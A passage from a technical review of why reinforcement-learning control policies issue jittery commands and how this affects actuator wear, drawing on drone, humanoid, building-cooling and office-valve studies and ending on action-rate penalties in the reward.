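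CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63 per cent on average, and the mean return was at least as high as the ordinary policy's in all ten combinations of task and algorithm. On the walker with PPO, the score fell from 1.68 to 0.41 while the return rose from 3,510 to 4,071. Much smoother policies with the same return therefore exist, and ordinary training didn't find them. The researchers chose the smoothest penalty setting that kept the return near its ordinary level, so the comparison doesn't show that every smoothing penalty preserves the return.

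### State motion and noise motion

After training, a policy is normally a fixed function, so the same observation always produces the same command. The command can change only if the observation changes, either because the plant moves or because the sensor noise does. If s is the true state and ε the noise, the policy observes s + ε, and Ahn and colleagues write the command's rate of change as

da/dt = J · ds/dt + J · dε/dt

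J is the policy's Jacobian, a table of slopes for how much each command changes with a small change in each observed quantity. Its norm, ‖J‖, is the policy sensitivity, which is the largest change in the command per unit of change in the observation, in any direction.

The state term, J · ds/dt, is the policy's response to real motion. Some of this response is necessary, since a drone that tips over has to change its motor commands. The term depends only on the policy's slopes in the direction the plant is moving. When it is small, the policy has temporal smoothness, meaning that its commands change little from one step to the next along the system's path.

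Low sensitivity helps keep the state term small, but it isn't always enough. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, trained simulated humanoids with a penalty on J itself. They suggest that the penalty worked less well for a backflip because the body's state changes so quickly that even an insensitive policy issues fast-changing commands.

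The noise term, J · dε/dt, is useless to the task. Noise can shift the observation in any direction, including directions in which the plant never moves, so only the full sensitivity limits the response:

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J · ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ · ‖dε/dt‖

Keeping ‖J‖ small everywhere gives spatial smoothness, which means that any two nearby observations produce similar commands, even if they differ only by noise.

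If sensor noise is independent at every reading, it makes consecutive readings differ by about 1.4 times its standard deviation, however short the interval. Doubling the number of commands per second therefore doubles the actuator travel caused by noise, but not the travel caused by the plant's motion, because the plant moves no faster than before.

To measure how much noise adds to jitter, Ahn and colleagues added errors to every sensor reading of the hopper and walker policies they had trained on clean observations. At the highest setting, the errors ranged up to half of each reading's usual standard deviation. The smoothness score of the ordinary SAC walker rose from 1.27 to 2.59, and its return fell from 4,189 to 2,902. Without noise, the ordinary hopper and walker policies already had smoothness scores about half to three quarters as high as at the highest noise level. Sensor noise makes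 jitter worse, but these policies jittered without it. The test doesn't exactly separate the effect of noise from that of changes in the body's state, because commands that respond to noise also shake the body, which adds to the state term.

### The gain example

A small example shows why training can favour high sensitivity. Suppose x is the deviation of a plant from its target, and each command a, between −1 and +1, changes it according to

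x′ = x + 0.01 · a

where x′ is the deviation one step later. The controller minimises the sum of x² over all future steps, plus r · a² if commands carry a cost. Write b for 0.01 and P · x² for the lowest total cost that can follow from x. The best command minimises

x² + r · a² + P · (x + b · a)²

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = −K · x, with the gain

K = b · P / (r + b² · P)

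The minimum must equal P · x² again. Substituting the best command and simplifying leaves the discrete Riccati equation for this plant:

b² · P² = r + b² · P, so P = ½ · (1 + √(1 + 4r/b²))

Without an action cost, r is zero, P is 1 and the gain is 1/b = 100. A sensor error of 0.01 then moves the command by 1.0, from off to full power. With a cost of 0.01 · a², P rises to about 10.5 and the gain falls to about 9.5. The same sensor error now moves the command by about 0.095.

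The lower gain corrects deviations more slowly. For deviations of up to 0.01, which need no more than full power, the gain of 100 removes the whole deviation in one step. The gain of 9.5 removes 9.5 per cent of what remains at each step, so it takes about 7 steps to halve a deviation and 46 to reduce it to a hundredth of its original size. At 100 commands a second, 46 steps take nearly half a second, compared with a hundredth of a second for the gain of 100. The sum of x² after a disturbance is also 5.5 times as large with the lower gain.

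The high gain loses this advantage if the sensor is noisy and little else disturbs the plant. Suppose each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.001. A gain of 100 turns each error into an equal deviation of the plant at the next step, and the command varies with a standard deviation of 0.14. With a gain of 9.5, the standard deviation is only 0.00022 for the plant and 0.01 for the command, so the lower gain scores better even on the original cost, x² alone. If random pushes also disturb the plant, they must be nearly half as large as the sensor errors before the gain of 100 scores better.

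Training in a simulator with perfect sensors favours the gain of 100, because the faster response raises the score and there is no sensor noise to amplify. On the real plant, the same gain produces both the useful corrections and the jitter.

### Errors in the critic's gradient

The example assumes that the controller has the exact score of each command. SAC and TD3, a related algorithm that trains a deterministic policy, have only the critic's estimate, Q, and adjust the policy by following the slope of Q. Small errors in the critic can therefore cause large errors in the command.

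Without an action cost, moving the command in the example by its full scale from the optimum lowers the score by only 0.0001, because each command has so little effect on the plant. An error of 0.0002 in the critic's slope then shifts the command that appears best by 1.0. With an action cost of 0.01 · a², the same error shifts it by only 0.009. If the error changes sign from one state to the next, a policy that follows the critic will jump between different commands, even without sensor noise.

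In *ZAPS-DA*, Shamass (2026) calls this the flat Q-landscape problem. Because a car's inertia averages out fast steering movements, the critic's estimates for smooth and jittery commands hardly differ. To test whether the jitter was useful, Shamass trained a second policy to imitate a smoothed version of the first one's commands. In one driving simulator, the second policy had 14 to 21 times less steering jitter, with no significant difference in successful trips or crashes over 150 paired runs. Its reward was 6.3 per cent lower, a difference that was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. This supports the claim that the jitter achieved very little. A flat landscape explains why training doesn't remove jitter, but something else, such as errors in the critic, must cause it.

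Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, derive how the critic's shape determines the policy's sensitivity. At the best command a*, the slope of Q with respect to a is zero. As the state changes, a* has to move so that the slope stays zero. For a single command and a single state variable, this gives

da*/ds = − (∂²Q/∂a∂s) / (∂²Q/∂a²)

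The numerator measures how quickly the critic's slope changes with the state. The denominator is the curvature of the peak, which is small when the peak is flat. For the example, the formula again gives gains of 100 and 9.5. The action cost makes the numerator about 10 times larger and the curvature about 110 times larger, so the sensitivity falls.

With several commands and state variables, the two derivatives become matrices. If M is an upper limit on the size of the numerator and μ a lower limit on the curvature, the policy's sensitivity is at most M/μ. This bound requires the critic to curve downwards in every direction at the best command. Lee and colleagues measured ordinary TD3 critics on six simulated tasks and found this curvature in only 14 to 47 per cent of visited states on five of them, but in almost all on the sixth, a simple reaching task. They therefore treat the bound as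 a motivation for their method, not as a guarantee.

The formula also fails when the best command lies at the edge of its range. There, a small change in the critic's slope has no effect unless the slope changes sign, and then the best command can jump across the whole range. Lee and colleagues say that policies of this type rarely reach their limits in practice. That is hard to reconcile with the histograms of Seyde and colleagues, in which walker policies trained with a different algorithm mostly used the outermost commands.

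To test the explanation, Lee and colleagues developed PAVE, which changes only the critic's training. It adds three terms to the critic's loss:

- a penalty on changes in the slope when small random noise shifts the state
- a penalty on changes in the slope between consecutive states
- a penalty on peaks that are too flat

The rule for updating the policy is unchanged, so any smoothing of the commands must come from the critic. The paper also measures gradient flips, the share of steps at which the critic's preferred direction of change turned by more than 90 degrees from the previous step. The table gives averages for TD3 over five training runs, with the ordinary policy first and PAVE second.

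| Task | Smoothness score | Gradient flips | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 1.81 → 0.54 | 18.4% → 3.3% | 228 → 265 |
| Pendulum | 1.59 → 0.35 | 25.4% → 2.3% | −169 → −168 |
| Reaching arm | 0.053 → 0.039 | 1.6% → 1.0% | −3.55 → −4.02 |
| Ant | 2.04 → 1.77 | 35.5% → 33.3% | 4,299 → 4,649 |
| Hopper | 2.72 → 0.95 | 16.5% → 7.3% | 3,056 → 3,305 |
| Walker | 1.99 → 1.27 | 9.0% → 1.4% | 4,834 → 5,563 |

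PAVE made commands smoother on all six tasks, and the return fell only on the reaching task. The same was true of smoothness with SAC, though the gains were smaller on most tasks. The ant results also fit the explanation, since PAVE hardly reduced the ant's gradient flips and its commands had the smallest proportional gain in smoothness. On the walker, PAVE removed most of the flips but lowered the smoothness score by only about a third. The rest of the score may have come from necessary movement or from jitter with another source.

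Counting flips ignores the size of the gradient. Near the command with the highest critic value, the gradient is close to zero, so its direction can reverse without much effect on the policy. Some reversals are also correct, such as when a hopper's leg stops pushing and has to retract.

Tests of the individual terms were less consistent. In one experiment on the walker, the two penalties on slope changes, used without the curvature term, lowered the smoothness score from 1.99 to 1.50. In another, on different hardware, the same pair raised it from 1.83 to 2.10. Lee and colleagues cite the rise as evidence that the curvature term is essential, but the disagreement suggests that these results vary a good deal between sets of training runs. The complete method improved smoothness in both experiments.

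General-purpose ways to smooth a critic did worse. On the lunar lander and the walker, spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer's output can change with its input, gave perfectly smooth policies that failed at the task. Penalising the size of the critic's slope made the lander's commands rougher at every penalty strength tested.

PAVE's results show that the critic is one cause of jitter, but they leave room to doubt Lee and colleagues' claim that it is the root cause and that penalising the policy treats only a symptom. On the lunar lander, CAPS, which penalises the policy directly, cut the smoothness score from 1.81 to 0.70. Yet M, their measure of how much the critic's slope changes, rose from 990 to 1,218, and fewer states had a proper peak. A policy can therefore be much smoother than the critic that trains it. Combining CAPS with PAVE on the same task gave the same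 score as PAVE alone, 0.54, which suggests that the two methods remove largely the same jitter.

The explanation also doesn't apply directly to PPO, which tries random commands and makes those that do better than expected more likely, rather than following the critic's slope. PPO policies jitter too, and on the walker in Ahn and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary PPO policy had a higher smoothness score than the SAC policy.

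Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, argue that the critic's estimation errors push policies towards extreme outputs, which appear as jitter on a real robot when noise disturbs its observations. This is the premise of their smoothing method, and better results with the method don't confirm that explanation of the jitter.

PAVE doesn't stop the commands from responding to sensor noise, although Lee and colleagues conclude that it separates the commands from disturbances in the input. When they increased the noise tenfold on the walker, the smoothness score rose from 1.30 to 1.86, so the commands did respond. The return hardly changed, falling from 5,569 to 5,537, because it didn't reflect that response.

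### Ideal actuators

Some jitter raises the score in the simulator but can't do so on a real machine. Many simulators instantly apply whatever torque the policy commands, but a real motor has limited bandwidth and can't follow commands above a certain frequency. In *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describe a common issue in which policies exploit ideal actuators with abrupt, jerky motions that earn reward only in simulation. On the robot, the same commands still load the actuator but no longer produce the motion that earned the reward.

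Researchers who trained a 40-kilogram quadruped to trot and recover from falls passed the policies' commands through a low-pass filter that mimicked the motors' limits. The filter's 5 Hz cut-off let through the gait's motion, which repeated 1.67 times a second. The policies ran smoothly on the real robot.

However, the training loss also included a term that discouraged high torque, and a stricter filter with a 3 Hz cut-off smoothed the commands again on the robot. The smooth motion therefore isn't evidence of how much jitter the ideal actuators would have caused. To isolate the effect of the motor limits, a researcher would have to train policies with and without them, keep everything else the same, and compare the raw commands. The mechanism is plausible because a policy can't gain from a fast command that has no effect in training, but how much of the jitter it explains in practice remains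 a conjecture.

### Delay

Delay can make a policy oscillate even if the sensor is perfect and the actuator is strong enough. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators leave out computation delay because they advance the physics only after the policy has returned its command. A real robot keeps moving while its sensors, computer and communication links work, so each command responds to an old measurement.

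In the gain example, suppose each command is based on the deviation one step earlier. With the gain of 100, the plant then follows

x′ = x − x₋₁

where x₋₁ is the previous deviation. If the deviation starts at 0.01 and was the same one step before, the commands run −1, −1, 0, +1, +1, 0 and then repeat. At 100 commands a second, the controller swings between full reverse and full forward about 17 times a second for as long as it runs, even though the sensor is perfect. With a delay of two steps, the oscillation grows until it reaches the command limits.

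With a gain of 9.5, the controller brings the deviation to zero without oscillation at a delay of one step and remains stable up to a delay of about 16 steps. A less sensitive controller responds more slowly, but it tolerates more delay as well as more noise.

Real delays can exceed that margin. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* reports tests on a hydraulic off-road vehicle.

 

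The researchers (2023) measured delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the suspension and 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for the throttle. At 100 commands a second, even the gain of 9.5 would be unstable with a delay of 0.2 seconds. An early version of the vehicle's learned controller sent erratic bang-bang signals to the suspension, but the tests don't establish that delay caused them. The researchers included the measured delays when they trained their controllers.

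Delay, unlike ideal actuators, has been tested directly as a cause of jitter. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, trained a SAC policy in simulation to move the two control surfaces of a small aircraft. The policy oscillated in flight but not in the simulator. Increasing the simulated delay reproduced the oscillation, and training with a delay of 100 milliseconds nearly removed it. This is good evidence that delay caused the oscillation on this aircraft. How often delay explains jitter on other machines depends on how long their delays are and how sensitive their policies are.

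### Exploration noise

To explore during training, a policy usually draws random numbers independently at each step. If this randomness stays on after training, it directly causes jitter. This source of jitter is easy to remove, and Bøhn and colleagues switched off the randomness for their flights because that tends to give smoother commands and better performance.

Xie and colleagues propose that exploration noise also has a lasting effect. Noise sampled independently at each step has equal energy at every frequency the control rate allows. Their humanoid received 30 commands a second, which can carry frequencies up to 15 Hz, so a third of the noise energy lay above 10 Hz. Some of these fast, random movements happen to earn high rewards, so the algorithm makes them more likely, and the network learns to produce them even without the noise.

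The humanoid had to imitate recorded human movements, and Xie and colleagues chose 10 Hz as the cutoff because it is roughly the highest frequency at which people can control their own movements. Without smoothing, 9 per cent of the energy in the policy's commands was above 10 Hz for walking, and 27 per cent for both a backflip and a table tennis drill. With the penalty on the Jacobian and the same type of network, the shares fell to 2 per cent for walking, 4 per cent for the backflip and 6 per cent for the table tennis drill.

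These figures confirm that high sensitivity accounts for much of the fast movement and that the tasks didn't require it. But every policy in the comparison trained with the same exploration noise, so the experiment can't show that the noise caused the sensitivity. Testing that would require varying the noise, for example by replacing the independent draws with slowly changing random commands, and then comparing the trained policies with all randomness switched off.

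## What has been reported on robots, in buildings and in process plants

A few reports on learned controllers and wear describe a motor overheating or a part breaking. More often, researchers measured the controller's commands, which show how hard it works the actuators but not how the actuators age. Other reports warn that equipment could be damaged, or describe rules that limit switching.

The most direct evidence comes from test flights of a racing drone, reported in *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020). *Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the commands of simulated humanoid robots on thousands of recorded movements.

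Four field trials cover heating and cooling. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues ran the cooling plants at two large sites (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues controlled a valve in an office near Zurich (*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, 2024). Guo, Ham and colleagues ran their trial in a test facility in California (*Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, 2025). Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues ran theirs in an occupied house in Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025).

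| Type of evidence | Case | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Heating or damage | Neuroflight drone controller | Motors overheated; current nearly three times that of a PID controller |
| Heating or damage | Xu and Tran's pendulum cart | A plastic wheel broke in under two seconds |
| Measured commands | Successor to Neuroflight | Slower, weaker oscillation and lower current |
| Measured commands (simulation) | XPENG humanoid | More high-frequency energy on 4,309 of 4,319 clips without smoothing |
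| Measured commands (simulation) | Model of an office building | Steadier commands from one learning algorithm than from another |
| Warning or safeguard | Cooling plants at two sites | Chillers may cycle at most once every two hours |
| Warning or safeguard | Office near Zurich | Possible equipment damage limits the use of learned control |
| Warning or safeguard | House in Indiana | Exploration could strain equipment |

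### The Neuroflight drone and its successor

Neuroflight is flight software from a group at Boston University. It replaces the PID controller of a small racing drone with a neural network that drives the four motors directly. The group trained its policies with PPO in a simulator and then loaded them onto the drone.

Only one of dozens of policies that had performed well in simulation was controllable in real flight. The group found it by trial and error, using basic flight tests. Mysore and colleagues, from the same group, obtained a copy and compared it with a PID controller and with policies from their own training method, RE+AL.

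| Controller | Average tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Average current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| RE+AL | 4.20 | 5.86 |

The Neuroflight policy followed the pilot's commands almost as accurately as the PID controller, but it drew 2.8 times the current. If the current in the motor windings rose in the same proportion, the windings produced about eight times (2.8 squared) as much heat. The motors overheated, and the researchers limited the flights to prevent hardware failures. They report no temperatures or burnt-out motors. The test was short and doesn't show how long the motors would have lasted.

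Rapid oscillation in the command signals accounts for much of the extra current. The strongest high-frequency oscillation in the Neuroflight policy's commands was at about 330 Hz, or 660 reversals a second. The RE+AL network issued about 730 commands a second. If the older Neuroflight network ran at a similar rate, its commands reversed at nearly every step.

The Neuroflight reward included a penalty for abrupt commands. At each step it subtracted 100 times the largest change in any motor's command, with commands scaled from 0 to 1. But it also added a bonus of up to 1,000 points for keeping motor output low while the tracking error was small. At 34 per cent average output, roughly what the drone needs to hover, the bonus was 660 points. A jump of 10 percentage points in a motor's command reduced the reward by only 10 points, or 1.5 per cent of that bonus.

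This reward consistently produced smooth control in simulation, but the motor signals still oscillated strongly on the real drone, so a weak penalty can't be the whole explanation. Sensor noise or delay may have caused the oscillation, but the study didn't test this. Mysore and colleagues blame the reward, whose terms conflicted and differed in size by several orders of magnitude.

Their own method multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them, so good tracking could no longer make up for rough commands. It gave the policy the drone's rotation rates and the policy's own last command as inputs, and it trained on targets that varied continuously, as a pilot's do. Every policy trained this way could fly the real drone. The peak in the commands fell to about 130 Hz and had a much smaller amplitude, and the motors produced noticeably less heat. Because the method made all these changes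 at once, the flights don't show which mattered most.

On average, the RE+AL policies drew 74 per cent less current than the Neuroflight policy and 27 per cent less than the PID controller. The comparison with Neuroflight is based on a single policy, but small differences between flights are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The advantage over PID is less certain. The RE+AL policies averaged 5.86 amps with a reported spread of 3.1, so some may have drawn as much as the PID controller or more. The researchers also tuned the PID controller by the Ziegler–Nichols method, which is known for aggressive settings, and a gentler tuning might have used less current.

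Policies trained for more than about a million steps did better in the simulator but often worse on the drone, and their commands became noisier. Mysore and colleagues call this finding preliminary because their data were incomplete, but they suspect that the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator. If so, a policy's score can rise during training while the strain on the real motors grows.

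### The Athena-WBC humanoid

The drone's designers tried to discourage abrupt commands and only partly succeeded. Jiang and colleagues, at the Chinese company XPENG, tested a reward with no penalty for abrupt commands. They trained policies to make a simulated 80-kilogram humanoid imitate recorded human movements, from walking and squatting to high kicks.

The reference policy followed an existing training recipe called SONIC, whose reward includes penalties for effort, such as high torque, and for abrupt changes in commands and torque. A second policy was trained without these penalties. Its reward still penalized exceeding the limits on joint position, joint speed and torque, and letting the feet slip, but nothing in it discouraged constant movement within those limits.

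| Measure | Reference policy | Without effort and smoothness penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary movements | 98.18% | 99.46% |
| Success on a harder set | 91.81% | 95.33% |
| Mean squared command change per step | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| Share of command energy at 8 to 25 Hz | 0.9% | 6.3% |

The policy without penalties had a higher share of high-frequency energy than the reference policy on 4,309 of the 4,319 clips, so the increase in fast movement wasn't confined to difficult clips. Its commands zigzagged rapidly in a clip of the robot running backwards, for example, although both policies succeeded on that clip.

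How much extra wear these figures suggest depends on how the measures are defined. The command change is squared, so an increase of 2.7 times means that a typical change was about 1.6 times as large. The high-frequency figure is a share of each policy's energy, so it doesn't give the absolute strength of the jitter, but that very probably rose too, since the commands also changed more from step to step.

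Removing the penalties also reduced the robot's failures, by about 70 per cent on ordinary movements and 43 per cent on the harder set. By contrast, the simulated walkers of Ahn and colleagues lost no performance when smoothing removed most of their jitter. But the humanoid experiment removed two kinds of penalty together, so the improvement may have come from the freedom to use high torque in kicks and rapid turns rather than from jitter.

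Another variant supports this explanation. It was also trained without the effort and smoothness penalties in its reward, but with a smoothing term in the training loss. Its command changes were almost as small as the reference policy's, at 0.56, and its high-frequency share was lower, at 0.7 per cent. It still kept about 60 per cent of the improvement on ordinary movements and 45 per cent on the harder ones, so at least that part of the improvement didn't need jitter. The rest may have required some fast commands, or the smoothing term may have suppressed useful movements along with useless ones.

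The researchers consider the policy without smoothing unfit for deployment because of its high-frequency commands. Their final policy, made by combining several trained policies and training the result further, had a command change of 1.03, well below 1.46 but almost twice the reference value. They compared the policies in simulation and did not measure wear, so it is unknown how much of the difference would matter to a joint. The paper doesn't yet include systematic measurements on the real robot.

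Jiang and colleagues also noticed a slow sway in some movements, which stronger smoothing didn't remove. A slow sway changes the command only slightly at each step, so a penalty on step-to-step changes hardly affects it. Yet each swing may load a joint more than a faint tremor does. The paper doesn't give the size of the sway or the loads it caused, so it isn't clear whether the smoother policies would also cause less wear.

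### Broken parts on other robots

Reports of broken parts show that learned controllers can damage hardware, but they don't always show wear. Knee gears broke in soccer robots with learned controllers. The wheel on Xu and Tran's pendulum cart also broke, too soon for ordinary wear, so the likely cause was overload. A different approach would be needed to detect a part that survives every test but fails after a tenth of its normal life.

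Many robot studies don't record the data needed to tell these cases apart. Mysore and colleagues note that in an earlier study of learned drone control, some policies flew stably while others oscillated visibly or couldn't take off. That study measured oscillation of the drone's frame but didn't report the motor commands or their effect on the motors. Measurements of the frame alone would miss some of the strain on the motors.

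### Chillers that the policy couldn't switch

In buildings, the control interval is usually minutes instead of milliseconds, and the main risk is often starting equipment too many times. A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that cools water, which circulates through a building to cool the air. Its compressor is one of the most expensive parts to start and stop too often.

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, tested a learned controller on two groups of chillers, one serving several university buildings and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, and control alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's existing rules. After adjustment for weather and demand, the learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

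Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates, and the number of chillers, cooling towers and pumps in use. Its reward was the negative of the energy consumed. Constraints represented the comfort and equipment requirements, with 59 on the settings and 24 on measured quantities such as temperatures.

One constraint prevented the chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Without such a rule, a controller with a five-minute interval could run a chiller for one interval and stop it for the next, starting it six times an hour. That would still satisfy Danfoss's general limits on starts and running time. The two-hour rule allowed one-twelfth as many starts. Danfoss's figures may not apply to the large chillers in these trials, but they show that a slow control interval doesn't sufficiently protect every compressor.

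The rule made the learning problem much harder, because before switching off a chiller the controller would have to predict whether the remaining chillers could meet demand for the next two hours. Most other settings required predictions only 5 to 15 minutes ahead, and the learned model predicted 15 minutes ahead. The researchers therefore wrote a set of rules to choose the number of chillers, instead of leaving that choice to the learned model.

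The learned model never controlled when a chiller started, so the trials are poor evidence about short cycling by learned controllers. They do show that the model could save energy without controlling chiller starts.

Luo and colleagues gave the learned controller no influence over the order in which chillers start, another decision that affects wear. Plants with several chillers usually rotate this order so that no machine does most of the work. At these sites, constraints governed how running time was shared over several weeks, and the researchers left the order out because they judged this timescale too different from that of the other settings.

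The model chose the number of pumps and cooling towers, and the paper describes no two-hour rule for them, although it spells out only a few of its 59 constraints on settings. The controller also tried a less certain option in 5 per cent of its decisions, about 14 times a day, to collect information. Its search included more candidate values near the previous setting than far from it, which probably reduced large jumps. The researchers chose this method to allow fine adjustments, not to limit wear.

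Some of the energy saving came from moving work between machines. The controller often set the cooling towers to supply colder water than Trane's rules did. The towers then used more power, but the chillers used so much less that total consumption fell. This may extend the life of the chillers and shorten that of the tower fans, or it may have little effect on either, and an energy reward does not account for which machine is cheaper to replace.

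The learned controller operated under several safeguards. The building's management system checked each command and could modify it. If the controller violated a constraint by more than the permitted amount, or found no setting that satisfied every constraint, control automatically reverted to the old rules. Either company could also disable the controller, and someone then had to switch it back on by hand. Apart from the limit on chiller cycling, the safeguards that the paper describes respond to the current state of the plant. They wouldn't detect a pump that had started 50 times that day if each start was allowed.

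Luo and colleagues report how often each controller violated the constraints on measured quantities, but not how often the chillers, pumps or towers started. Comparing starts would have been fairly simple, because the controllers alternated on the same equipment. Even with Trane's crude "wear number", the sum of starts and running hours, they could have checked whether the energy savings coincided with heavier use.

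### A valve that moved every five minutes

In the trial near Zurich, Silvestri and colleagues used SAC to directly control a valve that sends cold water through the ceiling of a 23-square-metre office. Every five minutes during July and August 2023, the policy chose how far to open the valve. The reward penalised energy use and the square of any temperature deviation outside 22 to 24 degrees during working hours, but not valve movement.

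The policy reduced temperature violations by about 68 per cent compared with a controller based on fixed rules, while average energy use stayed about the same. The rule-based controller ran for only six days in late June, so the comparison depends on a correction for differences in outdoor temperature and sunshine.

Here the conventional controller, not the learned one, used bang-bang control. During the day, it opened the valve fully when the room was warmer than 24 degrees and closed it when the room was cooler than 22. The two-degree gap prevented rapid switching. The learned policy could choose intermediate openings, but it could also change the opening 288 times a day.

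At this rate, an average change of only 0.7 per cent of the valve's range per command adds up to twice the range each day, the same travel as one full opening and closing. The learned policy could easily have increased travel if the old controller opened the valve only once or twice a day, but it might have reduced travel if the old controller switched more often. The paper reports neither travel nor reversals, so it is unclear which happened.

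Silvestri and colleagues describe the valve commands on three hot days in August. The policy kept the valve almost fully open when it needed to bring the temperature back into range. It closed the valve after someone opened a door to a cooler room, and again when the weather cooled. The command spent long periods near its limit because the ceiling couldn't provide enough cooling, not because the policy was switching between extremes. Saturation, measured as the time a command spends at its limits, would be high here even though the valve barely moved.

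The researchers set every valve command below 10 per cent to zero, in line with the operating characteristics of the ceiling system. This also prevented the valve from staying barely open, a position that can damage the seats of some valves. But the rule has no hysteresis, so if the policy's output hovered around 10 per cent, the valve could jump repeatedly between closed and 10 per cent open.

The five-minute interval limits the harm. Even if the valve made such a jump at every step, it would travel the equivalent of about 14 full cycles a day, or 5,300 a year. A policy would have to move the valve through a full stroke at every step to produce about 53,000 cycles a year, which is close to the 60,000 that Emerson describes as very abusive in gas-purification plants. Small building valves, however, may not be built for such heavy use.

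In the office, the building's default controller took over automatically when the policy failed or lost its connection. Connection losses were frequent towards the end of the trial, and the researchers excluded days with more than two and a half hours of them. That is reasonable for comparing temperature and energy, but a measure of wear would need to include those days, since the valve may move each time control switches between the policy and the default controller.

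Silvestri and colleagues, citing a 2023 review, say that learned controllers aren't more common in real buildings partly because of the risk of equipment damage and extreme indoor conditions. This claim describes the field's concerns, and their trial doesn't provide evidence for or against it.

### A test office and an occupied house

Guo and colleagues tested a learned controller at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in a room set up as an office with six desks and heated mannequins in place of workers. The controller used a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the value of each option on a fixed list and picks the one with the highest estimate. Between August and October 2023, it ran for 9 days and a rule-based controller ran for 22. The learned controller kept the room comfortable in some situations but not in others.

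The choice of algorithm affects wear because a DQN can only choose settings from a list. When two settings have nearly the same estimated value, a small change in the observation can switch the choice and make the actuator or its setpoint jump by at least one step. A finer list makes the jumps smaller but gives the algorithm more options to evaluate.

After the field test, Guo and colleagues compared the DQN in simulation with DDPG, whose policy can output any value in a range. When the set of possible actions was relatively large, DDPG gave more stable control actions, better comfort and lower energy use. This suggests that coarse choices can cause unnecessary movement, although the simulation compared commands and did not show the condition of a fan or damper. The result is relevant to much of the field, because a 2022 survey that they cite found that most learned controllers for heating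 and cooling choose between on and off or from a short list.

Mulayim and colleagues ran a learned controller and model predictive control (MPC) for a month each in the Indiana house. MPC uses a mathematical model of the building to plan ahead and revises its plan at each step. The learned controller used 22 per cent less energy than the existing controller and MPC used 20 per cent less, but MPC did better once the researchers took comfort into account.

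The house had a heat pump and a much less efficient electric backup heater. Earlier home trials had switched equipment on and off, in one case by setting the thermostat very high or very low. In this house, such jumps would have activated the backup heater. The learned controller therefore chose a level of electrical power, and a further step converted that level into a precise thermostat setting.

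So the researchers ruled out bang-bang setpoints to save energy, not to protect the compressor. The arrangement may still have protected it, because the thermostat and the heat pump's own controls remained between the policy and the compressor. Mulayim and colleagues also warn that exploration in a live building can cause discomfort, waste energy or strain equipment. Their policy first learned offline from historical data, which reduces trial and error in the house.

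Such trials are too short to show much about how equipment would wear over several years, even if all of it survived them. Mulayim and colleagues knew of four earlier peer-reviewed field studies of reinforcement learning in homes, which lasted 3, 5, 5 and 30 days. Their own trial lasted a month, bringing the total to 73 days. If a learned controller had started a compressor 12 times an hour, the most that Danfoss allows, throughout those 73 days, a contactor rated for 100,000 operations would have used up only about a fifth of its life.

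### From cooling plants to process plants

None of these trials took place in a chemical plant, a refinery or a power station. The chiller plants come closest, since they combine pumps, compressors, fans and valves under rules written by plant engineers. The trials there suggest that operators can use learned control for settings that change slowly and leave decisions about starting large machines to conventional control.

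The evidence from buildings is less useful for valves in fast process loops, because a flow controller may issue a command every second, or 86,400 a day, compared with 288 in the office near Zurich. At one command a second, an average change of 0.0023 per cent of the valve's range per command adds up to a full opening and closing every day. An average change of 1 per cent, if the valve followed it, would add up to 432 full cycles a day, or about 158,000 a year. That is more than twice the yearly total in Emerson's example of abusive service, though the valve might appear almost still on a chart.

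The simulated tests of noise filters for PID controllers measured this kind of movement, and Jha and colleagues modelled the wear of a simulated motor shaft. Neither result shows how fast a real valve wears under a learned policy.

Existing equipment can already record valve travel and compressor starts, so much of the missing information could be collected without new sensors. A plant could alternate daily between a learned and a conventional controller, as the chiller trials did, and compare these measurements under similar conditions. The trial would show any large increase in either within weeks, but measuring how much sooner the equipment failed would take far longer.

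## Putting the cost of wear into the reward

A designer can also penalize quantities such as valve travel and compressor starts in the reward. This avoids the problem of discounting, because each penalty applies in full when the actuator moves, however far off the failure is. The designer still has to decide what to penalize and how heavily.

### The action-rate penalty

The simplest charge is the action-rate penalty, which depends on the difference between consecutive commands. With a weight w, the reward becomes one of these:

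r_t − w · (a_t − a_(t−1))²

r_t − w · |a_t − a_(t−1)|

Suppose a command alternates between +0.05 and −0.05. Each change is 0.1, so with w = 1 the penalty per step is 0.01 in the squared form and 0.1 in the absolute form. The table gives the total penalty for four commands, each lasting ten steps.

| Command | Squared | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between +0.05 and −0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
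| Jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there | 1 | 1 |
| Alternates between +1 and −1 | 40 | 20 |

The absolute form penalizes total travel, so it suits parts that wear with travel, such as valve packing. The squared form hardly penalizes small jitter. With it, 100 steps of 0.1 incur the same penalty as a single jump from 0 to 1, although they cover ten times the distance. However, the squared form also penalizes a ramp less than a jump, which helps spare gears sudden changes in torque.

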